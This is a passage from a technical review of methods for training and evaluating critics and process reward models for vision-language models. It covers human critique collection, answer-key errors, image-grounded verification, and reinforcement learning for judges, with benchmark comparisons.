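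The method also has some of the same weaknesses as VisualPRM's. It assumes that the steps before the fork are sound because one path from them reached the right answer, so it too can miss a false step that the solver later repaired. If the solver never reaches the right answer, the question contributes no critiques of errors because there is no good path to compare with. Guessing is a problem for both methods. On a question with four options, a solver that guesses at random has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Liu and colleagues left out most multiple-choice and true-or-false questions because these often led to inconsistent annotations.

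### Critiques written by people

People can judge a step directly, without inferring its truth from later success, but they are slow and make mistakes. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in the way it collects data. The task is to describe short videos in up to 400 words, covering the subjects, scene, motion, spatial arrangement and camera work. A model drafts the caption, a trained expert critiques it, and the model revises the caption according to the critique. If the new caption is still wrong, the expert has to improve the critique and try again.

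That loop tends to expose poor critiques. Cen and colleagues want critiques to be accurate (making no false claims), complete (missing no errors) and constructive (explaining how to fix each error). "The man is not wearing white" is accurate, but a model can't use it to correct the caption, while "the man is wearing black, not white" supplies the missing fact. The critique in Critic-V's data that rejected a speed limit of 65 without mentioning the 50 on the sign has the same flaw.

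More than 600 people with experience in film, games or similar work applied to be expert annotators, and about 3 percent passed a series of six exams. Those who passed then had a month of paid training. A second expert reviewed every critique. Annotators earned bonuses for work without errors, and reviewers earned them for finding errors. The project collected about 20,000 sets, each with a draft, a critique and a revised caption.

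To find out how much each property matters, Cen and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro damage the finished critiques in one respect at a time. It replaced a correct point with a false one or added a false complaint, removed a necessary correction, or kept the complaint but deleted the fix. They trained a model on each version and tested it on writing captions, choosing the better of two captions, and writing critiques. They scored the captions and critiques with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words match a reference text. The table gives the percentage correct for the choice between captions, where guessing would score 50.

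| Critiques used in training | Captions (BLEU-4) | Choosing the better caption | Critiques (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By experts, reviewed | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| By experts, before review | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Corrections missing | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| False points added | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| By Gemini-2.5-Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |
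| By Gemini-2.5-Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |

False points in the critiques did the most harm, and took the model slightly below chance when it had to choose between captions. The three kinds of damage may not be equally severe, so this doesn't show that accuracy always matters most. Some of the loss in the last column is also automatic, since a model trained on altered critiques will write text that matches the originals less well. Choosing between captions doesn't have this problem, and all three kinds of damage lowered the score on that task by more than 20 points.

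The second row is perhaps the most useful for anyone planning to collect such data. Although highly selected and trained people wrote these critiques, reviewing them raised the accuracy of the choice from 73.1 to 89.8 percent. Critiques by Gemini-2.5-Pro, a model from 2025, were worse for training than the experts' unreviewed ones, even when the model could watch the video. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

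### Natural and inserted errors side by side

None of these projects trained the same critic once on natural errors and once on inserted ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, but with tables given to the model as text. The errors resemble perceptual ones, in that a solver cites a value from the wrong row or column, or skips a row when listing all of them. But a critic can catch them without vision, so the comparison addresses the choice of training errors but not visual perception.

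For the natural version, Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions about Wikipedia tables and used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to mark which parts of the answers contained such an error. They then trained Critic-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on these labels, first by supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 examples and then by GRPO on 5,712.

For the other version, Critic-4B-Synthetic, simple rules introduced errors into correct answers. The rules swapped a value with one from another row or column, deleted a table row that the answer relied on, or deleted an item from a list in the answer. To make sure that the change mattered, a case was kept only if Qwen3-8B's final answer changed when it tried again.

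The test used 3,600 pieces of text, half of them with errors, from three solvers' answers to three sets of questions. Critic-4B reached an F1 score of 78.2, compared with 69.5 for the same model before training. (F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the critic reports.) Critic-4B improved for every solver and every set of questions, although all its training answers came from one solver and one set. Critic-4B-Synthetic improved on answers from that solver or to that set of questions. It did worse than the untrained model on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and on answers by Llama4-Scout, a different type of solver. Yang and colleagues suspect that it learned peculiarities of the artificial errors.

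This is good evidence that a critic can learn from natural errors, but Sonnet 3.7 labelled both Critic-4B's training data and the test, although it also had the correct answers for the test. If its labels are consistently biased, Critic-4B could have learned that bias and scored higher for reasons unrelated to natural errors. The advantage is probably limited, because three doctoral-level annotators checked 100 of the test labels and agreed with about 93 percent.

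The correct answers were important for those labels because the text being checked can mislead a labeller, just as it can mislead a critic. In one example, a solver read the gold column by mistake and reported that the Soviet Union won seven silver medals. Sonnet 3.7 approved every figure in the list when it didn't have the answer key, but with the key it noticed that the Soviet Union had won three silvers.

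### When the answer key is wrong

All the automatic methods above rely on an answer key, and collecting failures disproportionately selects questions where the key is wrong. This problem gets worse as solvers improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have the wrong stored answer, and a solver judges 90 percent of the images correctly. It will make real mistakes on 95 of the 950 sound questions. It will also answer 45 of the other 50 correctly and be marked wrong, so about a third of its 140 apparent failures are errors in the key. For a solver that is right 98 percent of the time, the numbers are 19 and 49, and the share rises to 72 percent.

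In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated yes-or-no questions from the annotations of two large image collections and gathered pairs of questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B disagreed with the stored answers. One of them checked 100 of these failures by hand. Only 45 were clear mistakes by the model. The stored answer was wrong in 37, and the other 18 were ambiguous. In one rejected case, the annotation listed a sandwich on a plate that held chicken.

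They used these failures to train the VLM to answer questions, not to train a critic. But VisualPRM and MMC also compare a solver's answers with an answer key, so an error in the key would cause sound steps to be marked as errors, or produce a critique of a correct solution. MMC's filter wouldn't remove that critique, because it checks the revisions against the same key.

To clean the data, Qi and Wang had three VLMs answer each question from the image without seeing the stored answer, and kept a pair only if a majority agreed with the stored answers to both questions. This filter removed about two-thirds of the failures. On the hand-checked sample, it rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but also a third of the model's real mistakes. The rejected mistakes may well include errors that the checking models also make, which a critic would have particular reason to learn.

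Even when failures are labelled correctly, a model trained on them can learn patterns in the wording of the questions and appear to have repaired its mistakes. A simple classifier given only the questions' wording, without the images, solved 73.2 percent of the failure pairs that Qi and Wang had set aside for testing. The wording followed patterns, particularly in negated questions such as whether there is no toaster to the left of a knife.

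Training on unchecked failures made the model worse on a separate, hand-labelled test whose questions were drawn whether or not the model had failed on them. The share of pairs it answered correctly fell from 87.4 to 80.8 percent, and its accuracy on negated questions about absent objects fell from 88.0 to 4.0 percent. Training on the checked failures raised the overall figure to 92.4 percent, mostly through better judgements about where objects are, but accuracy on negated questions still fell, from 88.7 to 79.7 percent. The same model scored 88.9 percent on negated questions from the set-aside failures, so anyone who tested it only on failures would have thought negation was fixed. The models trained on checked and unchecked data scored almost the same on the five standard benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development.

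They also trained a model on randomly drawn checked pairs, most of which the original model had answered correctly. The new model scored 92.0 percent on the hand-labelled test, nearly as high as the model trained on checked failures. In this case, checking the labels helped far more than focusing on the model's mistakes.

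## How can a critic be made to check claims against the image?

Good training labels don't improve a critic's perception. If it reads February's bar as 40, it will approve the misreading in Solution A, no matter how many critiques it was trained on. Menon, Iscen and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *CAVIAR*. To correct a solver's visual mistakes, a critic would need more reliable vision than the solver, but anyone with such a model could use it to answer the question instead.

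### What a critic can catch without the image

Menon and colleagues avoid the problem by not showing their critic any images. Their system, CAViAR, answers questions about videos, some of them hours long. A model writes short programs that call video tools, such as one that retrieves relevant frames and one that looks for when an event happens, and it reads each result before writing the next program. The model tries three strategies, each with a different set of tools. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, then reads the written records of all three and picks the most promising. Instead of training this critic, Menon and colleagues put four examples in its prompt, each showing which strategies had succeeded on an earlier question.

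A critic that reads only text can catch a bad sum like the one in Solution B. It can also detect that two steps contradict each other, that a conclusion doesn't follow, or that a tool has returned something useless. In one of CAViAR's examples, the question depends on when a snake discovers a boy, and the tool returns 21 time ranges, including one in which a scorpion finds him. That result is clearly unreliable even without the video. But Solution A is consistent throughout, and nothing in its text shows that February's bar ends at 30. If the critic had several solutions to compare, a disagreement about February would be a clue, unless they all contained the same misreading.

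On LVBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about long videos, Gemini 1.5 Flash (a 2024 model) got 47.1 percent right with the tools alone and 62.0 percent with the critic. Most of this gain seems to come from avoiding unreliable tools, since the model reached 59.8 percent without a critic when Menon and colleagues gave it only the tools that worked best on the test questions. The critic is still useful because nobody would know the best tools in advance, but choosing a strategy for each question added only 2.2 points to the best fixed choice, and only 0.7 on Neptune, a second set of video questions. These results are good evidence that a text-only critic can judge a method, but little evidence about whether it can find a false statement.

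The critic's advantage also depended on having strategies to compare. In another version, the model followed only one strategy, rated its confidence in its work after each step, and continued until it was confident. Its accuracy fell to 39.9 percent, partly because it kept gathering irrelevant information after low ratings.

### Returning the exact words that are wrong

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, do the reverse and train a critic, Perceval, to find only perceptual errors. Perceval receives the image, the question and the solver's answer. It picks out the statements about the image, checks each one against the image in a written analysis, and returns a list of the exact strings that are wrong. For Solution A, the list should contain "February's bar stands at 40". If Perceval finds no perceptual error,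 it returns a fixed sentence saying that the response is correct. It should return this sentence for Solution B, even though the sum is wrong.

If the critic quotes the incorrect part of an answer word for word, a program can find it with a text search. The program can then cut the answer off just before the error and let the solver continue from there, or penalize only the quoted words when training the solver.

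Min and colleagues built the training data in four stages:

1. **Query selection.** They took most questions from visual search collections, where the solver has to find a particular object in a large image, and added a few on mathematics and general topics.
2. **Solver answers.** Small open models from the Qwen2.5-VL family answered each question three times. Their misreadings supplied natural errors.
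3. **Checks by a strong model.** A stronger VLM, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, checked each answer step by step and wrote its findings in Perceval's format.
4. **Fine-tuning.** Versions of Qwen2.5-VL with three and seven billion parameters learned to imitate these checks.

This pipeline relies on a stronger model's perception during training. Afterwards the small critic has to reach the same verdicts using only its own perception, and it may have learned what a good check looks like without being able to detect what the stronger model detected. It will also have learned from any errors the stronger model missed.

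Min and colleagues don't report how many errors Perceval finds or how often it raises false alarms. They judge it by how much it helps solvers, and their only ablation (a test that changes or removes one part of a system) varies the penalty for flagged words during solver training. A heavy penalty made the solver worse than no penalty. They suspect this is because flagged strings also contain harmless words, such as articles and prepositions. The ablation gives some evidence about the harm of flagging whole phrases, but it doesn't measure how much Perceval's use of the image contributes.

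### Checking the premises before scoring the steps

Perceval reads the solver's claim before it looks for evidence, so the claim may influence what it sees. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues separate the two with a method called explicit visual premise verification (EVPV). One model lists facts from the image without seeing any solution, and a program compares this list with what the solver claims to have seen. The method works as follows:

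1. **Checklist.** A prompt tells the solver to state, for each step, the visual fact that the step relies on, or "null" if there is none.
2. **Evidence.** An extractor reads the image and the question once and lists the facts needed to solve the problem. These can be numbers, relations (two lines are parallel) or structures (a cone sits on a cylinder), and each comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. The same list serves for every solution to that question.
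3. **Reliability.** The program gives each claim on the checklist a support score p. For a number, p is the extractor's confidence if the claimed and extracted values differ by less than 15 percent of the claimed value, and 0 if they differ by more or the extractor has no such fact. A claim that the program can't interpret gets 0.5. The reliability r of the whole solution is the geometric mean of the M scores,

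r = [(p₁ + ε) · (p₂ + ε) · … · (p_M + ε)]^(1/M), with ε = 0.000001.

4. **Effect on the rewards.** A step verifier, which is a process reward model, estimates the probability u that a step is correct. The step's base reward is 2u − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. If the step relies on the image, its final reward is

α · (2u − 1), where α = σ(10 · (r − 0.5)).

Steps marked "null" keep their base reward.

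Suppose the extractor reads the umbrella chart correctly, with a confidence of 0.95 for each bar, and the verifier gives each step of Solution A a 90 percent chance of being correct, for a base reward of 0.8. The claims about January and April each get a support score of 0.95. The claim of 40 for February gets 0 because it differs from the extracted 30 by a quarter of the claimed value. The reliability is then about (0.95 · 0.000001 · 0.95)^(1/3), or 0.01, and α is 0.007.

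| Step of Solution A | Relies on the image? | Support score | Base reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. January's bar stands at 20. | Yes | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| 2. February's bar stands at 40. | Yes | 0 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| 3. 20 + 40 = 60. | No | None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4. April's bar stands at 80, and 80 − 60 = 20. | Yes | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.006 |

Wang and colleagues rank whole solutions by converting each reward R to (R + 1)/2 and taking the geometric mean over the steps. EVPV lowers Solution A's score from 0.90 to 0.58. A correct solution with the same base rewards would stay at about 0.90, so the program would choose it over Solution A.

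The reward is less useful for locating errors. Because r is a single number for the whole solution, the true readings in steps 1 and 4 lose as much credit as the false one in step 2. Step 2 also doesn't get a negative reward, because α is always positive and can shrink a positive reward but can't make it negative. The support scores are a better way to find where Solution A went wrong.

The support scores can be wrong too. If the solver had read February's bar as 35, the difference would be only 14 percent of the claimed value, so the claim would pass and the solver's answer of 25 would look well supported. True claims can also fail. When annotators checked the extractor on 534 problems, 82 percent of its facts were right, and it found 92 percent of the facts the solutions needed. If it misses facts independently at that rate, about 23 percent of correct solutions that rely on three facts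 will contain a claim it can't support, and one such claim brings r close to zero. This matters less when the program only has to choose between solutions to the same question, since they often rely on the same missing fact.

The check also depends on the solver filling in the checklist reliably. In an audit of 1,780 steps, a small solver, InternVL2.5-8B, left out the visual fact for 10.6 percent of the steps that needed one, compared with 1.2 percent for the 38-billion-parameter version.

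### What the extracted facts contribute

Wang and colleagues tested versions of their critic on the VisualPRM test set, VisualProcessBench, where guessing gives about 50.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.5 |
| A caption instead of structured facts | 63.4 |
| No extracted facts | 62.1 |
| Facts shuffled so that they no longer match the right objects | 59.8 |
| Facts, but no image for the verifier | 54.9 |
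| Neither facts nor image | 48.2 |

The extracted facts add about five points for a verifier that can see the image, while scrambled facts are worse than none. Removing the image lowers the score more than removing the facts does, so the facts can't replace the image. The last row also suggests that a text-only critic can do little on visual mathematics, although this verifier was trained with images and might have done better if trained on text alone.

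The reliability score's contribution to these results is less clear. The benchmark counts a step as approved if its reward is above zero, and α can't change a reward's sign, so under the published formulas it can't change any verdict. The facts presumably help because the verifier receives them along with the step. In one published example, the solver places a graph's sharp corner at x = −2, while the extractor places it at x = 1. The system correctly rejects the solver's claim and the three steps that build on it. Wang and colleagues credit the low reliability score, but that score alone could only have made the rewards smaller. They also report that the benchmark score varies between 66.7 and 67.5 when they change the threshold of 0.5 in the formula for α, which should make no difference, so their program may not work exactly as they describe.

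The reliability score α can affect which of eight solutions the system picks as best, but a rough comparison suggests the effect is small. A simpler ranking ignores α and orders solutions by their share of steps with positive rewards. Across three sizes of solver, the usual ranking, which includes α, picked a correct solution only 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points more often. Part of this difference may come from the verifier's own confidence, which the simpler ranking also ignores.

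Wang and colleagues also attached EVPV to general VLMs prompted to judge steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 67.1 to 68.6, and the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B improved from 58.5 to 65.5. The second gain is surprising because the facts came from an extractor with only seven billion parameters, trained on data that Qwen3-VL-235B had written. Qwen3-VL-235B had seen the correct solutions when it wrote that data, so the extractor may have learned to pick out the relevant facts better than Qwen3-VL-235B could without the solutions. Still, the result suggests that a critic can gain a lot from a separate record of what is in the image, even if the model that made the record isn't better at perceiving images.

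### Asking another model

EVPV's extractor has to predict which facts the solutions will need. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the critic request information about the image as it goes through the steps.

They began by examining 57 steps that VisualPRM had misjudged:

| Why VisualPRM was wrong | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It missed a misreading of the image | 20 | 35.1% |
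| It gave a low score to a sound first step | 19 | 33.3% |
| It missed a wrong fact or formula | 8 | 14.0% |
| It gave a low score to a sound final step | 6 | 10.5% |
| Other reasons | 4 | 7.0% |

Kuang and colleagues blame VisualPRM's continuation-based labels for the 25 low scores given to sound first and final steps. The sound first steps usually just restated the problem. Better vision wouldn't fix these scores, but it might fix the missed misreadings, which make up about a third of the sample. Because the sample has only 57 steps, the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

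TIM-PRM first writes a plan for checking a step and determines whether the check needs more information. If so, it sends a question to a second VLM, normally Qwen3-VL-30B, which is given the image but not the solution. TIM-PRM then compares the reply with the step and labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect. In a published example, a solver adds up one product's sales in four stores from a heatmap. TIM-PRM queries the second VLM for the four values, receives 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirms the solver's total of 571.

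Asking the second model "Does February's bar stand at 40?" reveals the solver's claim and invites agreement. Asking "What value does February's bar show?" avoids this, an approach Kuang and colleagues call independent question asking. The second model can still answer with what is typical instead of what the image shows. In the test by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B said the pig had the usual number of legs, even though nobody had suggested a wrong number to it.

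To train TIM-PRM, Kuang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-30B write examples of such checks. They kept the solutions where the model's verdicts agreed with labels based on continuations, about 13,000 of 20,000, and used them to fine-tune versions of Qwen3-VL with two and eight billion parameters. Because most steps in the data were correct, a critic could do well by approving every step. Giving solutions with errors ten times the weight raised the two-billion-parameter critic's score on VisualProcessBench from 56.7 to 60.3.

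Kuang and colleagues didn't test a version that asks no questions, so the contribution of the visual check is uncertain. They did change the model that answers the questions:

| Critic with two billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training, without questions | 51.1 |
| Trained, with answers from a 2B model | 58.6 |
| Trained, with answers from an 8B model | 60.7 |
| Trained, with answers from a 30B model | 60.3 |

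Most of the improvement appeared even when the answers came from a model no larger than the critic, so it must have come from the training, from separating the question from the solver's claim, or from both. Answers from a larger model added about two points, with no further gain from 8B to 30B, although Kuang and colleagues describe the trend as a consistent scaling law.

The larger version of TIM-PRM was hardly better than its starting model at judging steps (61.7 against 61.1), but it was much better at finding the first wrong step, with an F1 score of 26.4 against 17.2. That is still low, though VisualPRM scored only 9.9. TIM-PRM's advantage over VisualPRM in judging steps is doubtful, because Kuang and colleagues measured 55.9 for VisualPRM, while Wang and colleagues list 62.0 on the same benchmark.

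### Knowing when to ask

TIM-PRM generates questions about roughly a fifth of the steps, and does so about as often for correct steps as for incorrect ones. Ideally, a critic would request help when it was likely to be wrong. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small critic to do something like this by allowing it to abstain.

OmniHallu checks descriptions of images, video and audio, as well as media that models generate from text. GPT-4.1 first splits the text into short claims that can each be true or false. For an image, an object detector checks whether the objects are there, and three large VLMs vote on claims about attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then weighs the evidence and gives a final verdict. Each sample takes about 15 seconds and costs about 12 cents.

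To reduce the cost, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B judges each claim first, as supported, unsupported or "abstain". The large models take over when it abstains, and its own verdict stands only if it assigns that verdict a probability above 0.85. Yang and colleagues trained this critic by GRPO with the reward

reward = 1.0 · R_label + 0.7 · R_evidence + 0.3 · R_calibration.

The first part rewards the critic for agreeing with human labels, and the second for agreeing with the large models. The third penalizes it for being confident about claims on which the large models disagree.

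The small critic alone scored 78.9, an average of F1 for true and false claims. When it could pass claims to the large models, it scored 80.5 and used them for 34.2 percent of samples, which cut the cost to about 5 cents. The score rose to 83.2 when the large models judged every sample and the small critic weighted their votes.

Abstention only helps if the critic's confidence matches its accuracy, because the critic doesn't send cases to the large models when it is confident, even if it has misread the image. Removing the calibration part of the reward lowered the score by less than two points, but the average gap between the critic's confidence and its accuracy grew from about 4 to 15 percentage points. Such a critic would score nearly as well on its verdicts but would be much worse at choosing which cases to send to the large models.

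In ablations, the full system's score on image descriptions fell from 83.0 to 77.6 without the vote among several models, and to 75.0 without the splitting into claims. Specifying exactly what to check therefore mattered at least as much as having several models vote. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.1 as the final judge lowered the score to 78.4, slightly below the 78.9 of UNIHD, an older system that also used GPT-4.1.

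Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a vote can't correct an error that all the voters share. This is a particular concern in their benchmark because the three VLMs that vote on image claims are also among the four models that wrote the image descriptions. Each VLM therefore sometimes checks its own descriptions, and the other voters may have similar weaknesses.

### The same model with a closer view

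*LOCI* (Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, August 2026) uses one model for every role, with no training. As the "locator", the model writes code that crops regions from the image. As the critic, it receives the question, the full image and the crops, and judges whether the visual evidence is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the critic gives the locator a description of what to look for next. After at most ten rounds, the locator answers. Because the critic checks the evidence before the locator answers, it might prevent a misreading rather than have to detect one later.

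In one example, the question is about the colour of a handbag. The locator's first crops miss the bag, and it mistakes the person's white shirt for the bag. The critic's feedback is that the crops don't focus on the right object and that the locator should find the person first and then crop the bag. The next crop shows that the bag is yellow.

Bousselham and colleagues tested the parts of the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on V\*, a set of 191 questions about details in complex images.

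| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 83.8% |
| Locator without a critic | 89.2% |
| Locator with a critic that sees the crops | 92.7% |
| Locator with a critic that also reads the locator's reasoning | 87.2% |
| The model receives crops of the correct regions | 98.2% |

The critic helped when it saw only the visual evidence, but it did harm when it also read the locator's reasoning, tending to accept the locator's mistaken explanations after a few rounds. The two critics differed by about ten answers out of 191, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but another comparison supports the same conclusion. A single model that located the evidence, verified it and answered with its own reasoning in view got 85.9 percent right while using slightly more text than LOCI. Taking the best of ten attempts used almost ten times as much text and reached only 89.0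 percent, so extra computation doesn't explain LOCI's advantage.

These results weaken the argument that a critic needs better vision than the solver. LOCI's critic is the same model as its locator, and it helps because it gets a closer view and doesn't read the locator's interpretation first. The last row of the table shows that Gemini could read nearly all the details once someone had found them. These results probably apply less to Solution A, where the bar is already large and the solver was looking in the right place. Enlarging the bar might make it easier to read but could also cut off the axis needed to determine its value.

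A locator and critic can also share a weakness even when they are separate. In a crowded street scene, the locator had to find a pillar box near a telephone booth but cropped a different dark, box-like object. The critic approved the crop as sufficient evidence, and the final answer was wrong. Bousselham and colleagues suggest training the critic on such lookalikes.

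## What does reinforcement learning add to a critic's judgement?

Perceval and TIM-PRM learned to check answers by imitating checks that larger models had written. In 2024, *LLaVA-Critic* applied this approach to grading by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, to reproduce about 113,000 judgements and their explanations. In 73,000 of these, GPT-4o scores a single answer and explains the score. In the other 40,000, GPT-4V or people label which of two answers is better, and GPT-4o explains why.

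This worked well by the standards of 2024. The correlation between the seven-billion-parameter model's scores and GPT-4o's rose from 0.36 to 0.73. Excluding ties, the model agreed with people's preferences between two answers 72.2 percent of the time, up from 64.0 percent and close to GPT-4o's 73.4 percent. DPO on the model's preferences raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on a visual chat test from 90.7 to 100.3, though DPO on preferences from the model before critic training raised it to 98.6.

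### What copying an explanation teaches

One of LLaVA-Critic's training examples compares a description of a small train that correctly gives it four red cars with one that gives it six. GPT-4o's explanation runs to about 90 words, but only a few of them depend on the picture. The rest, such as praise for a clearer depiction of the scene, would suit almost any comparison. Supervised fine-tuning weights every word equally, so a model can reduce its loss a great deal by learning how such explanations usually sound.

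The verdict also comes before the explanation in this example, so the explanation can't affect it. GPT-4o already had the preferred answer when it wrote the explanation, so it only had to justify that choice.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, measured how much a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained from copying this data. Its average on two benchmarks for judges, VLRewardBench and MM-RLHF, was 61.3 before training and between 61.9 and 62.5 after fine-tuning, depending on the version. Reinforcement learning on the 40,000 pairs, without the explanations, raised it to 68.1. Copying still had some use, since the best score on MM-RLHF, 77.0, came from a model that copied the explanations before reinforcement learning.

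### Rewarding the right choice

To make LLaVA-Critic-R1, Wang and colleagues removed GPT's explanations and evaluation criteria from the pairs. The model receives the image, the question and two answers, and generates its reasoning before choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Training again uses GRPO, and the reward has the same form as ViCrit's, with 0.9 for a choice that matches the label and 0.1 for the required format. GPT still influences the training, because about 25,000 of the 40,000 labels come from GPT-4V's ratings, but the model has to generate its own reasons for them.

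The table compares the resulting model with its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and with ThinkLite-VL-7B. ThinkLite-VL started from the same model and became a better solver through reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The two middle columns are controls that help explain the gains.

| Tests (average score) | Starting model | Told to reason first | Trained with format reward only | LLaVA-Critic-R1 | ThinkLite-VL |
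|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 57.2 |
| General image questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Reasoning about images | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Charts and diagrams | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning about videos | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

The training was meant to improve the model's judging, but it also improved its question answering. This was a surprise, because the model had only practised choosing between other models' answers. Its average score on the 22 image and video benchmarks that don't involve judging rose from 53.4 to 56.4. That is almost level with ThinkLite-VL's 56.7 and slightly ahead of three other models trained as solvers from the same starting point: Vision-R1, MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 5.7 percent, but that figure is relative and includes the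 two judging benchmarks.

The same training helped Llama-3.2-11B-Vision less. Its average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.2 to 48.4, and more than half of the total gain came from two tests of reasoning on academic problems, MathVision (23.6 to 30.9) and MMMU (43.2 to 49.0). On general image questions, the model gained only half a point.

### Why did the judge become a better solver?

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Checking two answers against an image may improve perception, because the model has to identify which one contradicts the picture. The required format may also improve reasoning by making the model work through the problem before it answers.

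The controls give some support to both. Telling the starting model to reason first, with no training, improved its scores on image and video reasoning. Training it with the format reward alone, which gave it no information about which answers were better, improved them a little more. Format accounts for almost half of the gain on these tests (1.8 of 3.7 points for images and 3.2 of 6.9 for videos). On general image questions, both controls did worse than the starting model while LLaVA-Critic-R1 did better, so it must have learned something from the labels that it didn't learn from the format.

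It is less clear that the model's perception improved. Its score on Blind, a test of simple visual judgements such as whether two lines cross, fell from 49.3 to 48.2. Practice with the labels could also have improved its reasoning or taught it to reason at greater length, and these controls can't separate those effects from better perception. The Llama results fit an explanation based on reasoning or format better than one based on perception.

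A more direct test would be to repeat the training with the images hidden. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Reward, Different Skills* that reinforcement learning can raise scores on vision-language benchmarks even when the model gets no visual information during training. In their own experiment, however, the gain depended on the images. A seven-billion-parameter model learned to find targets in crowded scenes, and its success rate on new, denser scenes rose from 42.5 to 87.5 percent. Training on blank grey images gave almost none of this gain. Pairing each training image with a caption that contained the answer cut the gain by nearly two-thirds, even though the model still received the image.

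By that logic, LLaVA-Critic-R1 would learn to use the image only from pairs in which the text doesn't give away the better answer. If one answer is obviously more careful or more complete, the model can earn the reward without using the image. Without a grey-image control, nobody knows how many of the 40,000 pairs can be judged from the text alone.

Judging and solving are also separate enough skills that training one can damage the other. ThinkLite-VL, which was trained as a solver, became a worse judge than its starting model. When Wang and colleagues then gave it critic training, its judging score rose from 57.2 to 64.9 and its average as a solver from 56.7 to 57.5. Training a model as a critic first and then as a solver lowered its judging score from 68.1 to 62.9 and hardly changed its average as a solver. During LLaVA-Critic-R1's critic training, its scores as a solver peaked around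 step 350 of 400 and then started to fall.

### Choosing among its own answers

A model that can both solve problems and judge answers can select its own best answer. On five benchmarks, Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 answer each question 128 times, then compare the answers in pairs and keep the winners until one was left after seven rounds.

| How the final answer is chosen | Average over five benchmarks |
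|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 54.9 |
| Most common of 128 answers | 58.3 |
| Knockout judged by the starting model | 59.4 |
| Knockout judged by LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 64.0 |
| Any of the 128 answers is right | 93.9 |

The critic training made a difference, since the starting model scored lower with the same 128 answers. The last row also includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so even a perfect judge of reasoning might not reach 93.9.

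A judge doesn't have to be very accurate for a knockout to work. Let p be the share of the remaining answers that are right, and q the chance that the judge picks the right answer when it compares a right one with a wrong one. After one round, the expected share is about

p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

If 30 percent of the answers are right and q is 0.6, the share of right answers reaches 63 percent after seven rounds. A majority vote could easily fail here, because one wrong answer might be more common than the right one. Small disadvantages also accumulate, so if q is 0.4, the share falls from 30 to about 9 percent. This could happen with the umbrella chart if LLaVA-Critic-R1 tended to misread February's bar, since it would both produce solutions like Solution A and prefer them to correct ones. The knockout also takes a lot of computation, because each question needs 127 comparisons on top of the 128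 answers.

### Answering the question before judging

*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to answer the question itself before judging other answers. The questions are about physical situations, mostly shown in videos of robots and of people handling objects. In one example, the goal is to cook vegetables in an oven, and the two proposed next steps are to press the start button or to push the tray further in. The critic first produces its own answer, which is to start the oven, because the tray is inside and the door is closed. It then chooses the proposed answer that agrees with its own.

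The training, which also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has two stages:

1. **Warm-up.** The model answers 800 questions about physical tasks and gets a reward for each correct answer. This takes 80 steps of GRPO.
2. **Critic training.** For 300 more steps, the model sees a question with one right and one wrong answer from other models. It writes its own answer, compares the two and names the better one.

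The reward in the second stage is

reward = 0.2 · (own answer is right) + 0.7 · (choice is right) + 0.1 · (format score),

where the first two brackets are 1 or 0 and the format score can also be 0.5.

On PhyCritic-Bench, a set of 225 pairs from the same project, the model's accuracy rose from 51.6 percent, hardly better than guessing, to 68.0 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 78.2 percent. The warm-up seems to have been important, since a model trained on judging in both stages reached only 62.2 percent. A model trained on solving in both stages scored 52.7 percent, so extra practice in solving did not replace practice in judging.

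The evidence for answering first is weaker. Accuracy fell to 64.4 percent without that step, and to 65.8 percent when the step was kept but correct answers were not rewarded. These are differences of eight and five pairs out of 225, so they could be chance. Changing the weight of the answer reward from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.4 lowered accuracy by about as much, to 65.8 and 65.3 percent. Removing the detailed criteria from the prompt lowered it to 63.9 percent. Small drops on two other benchmarks are at least consistent with a benefit from answering first.

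### When the critic's own answer is wrong

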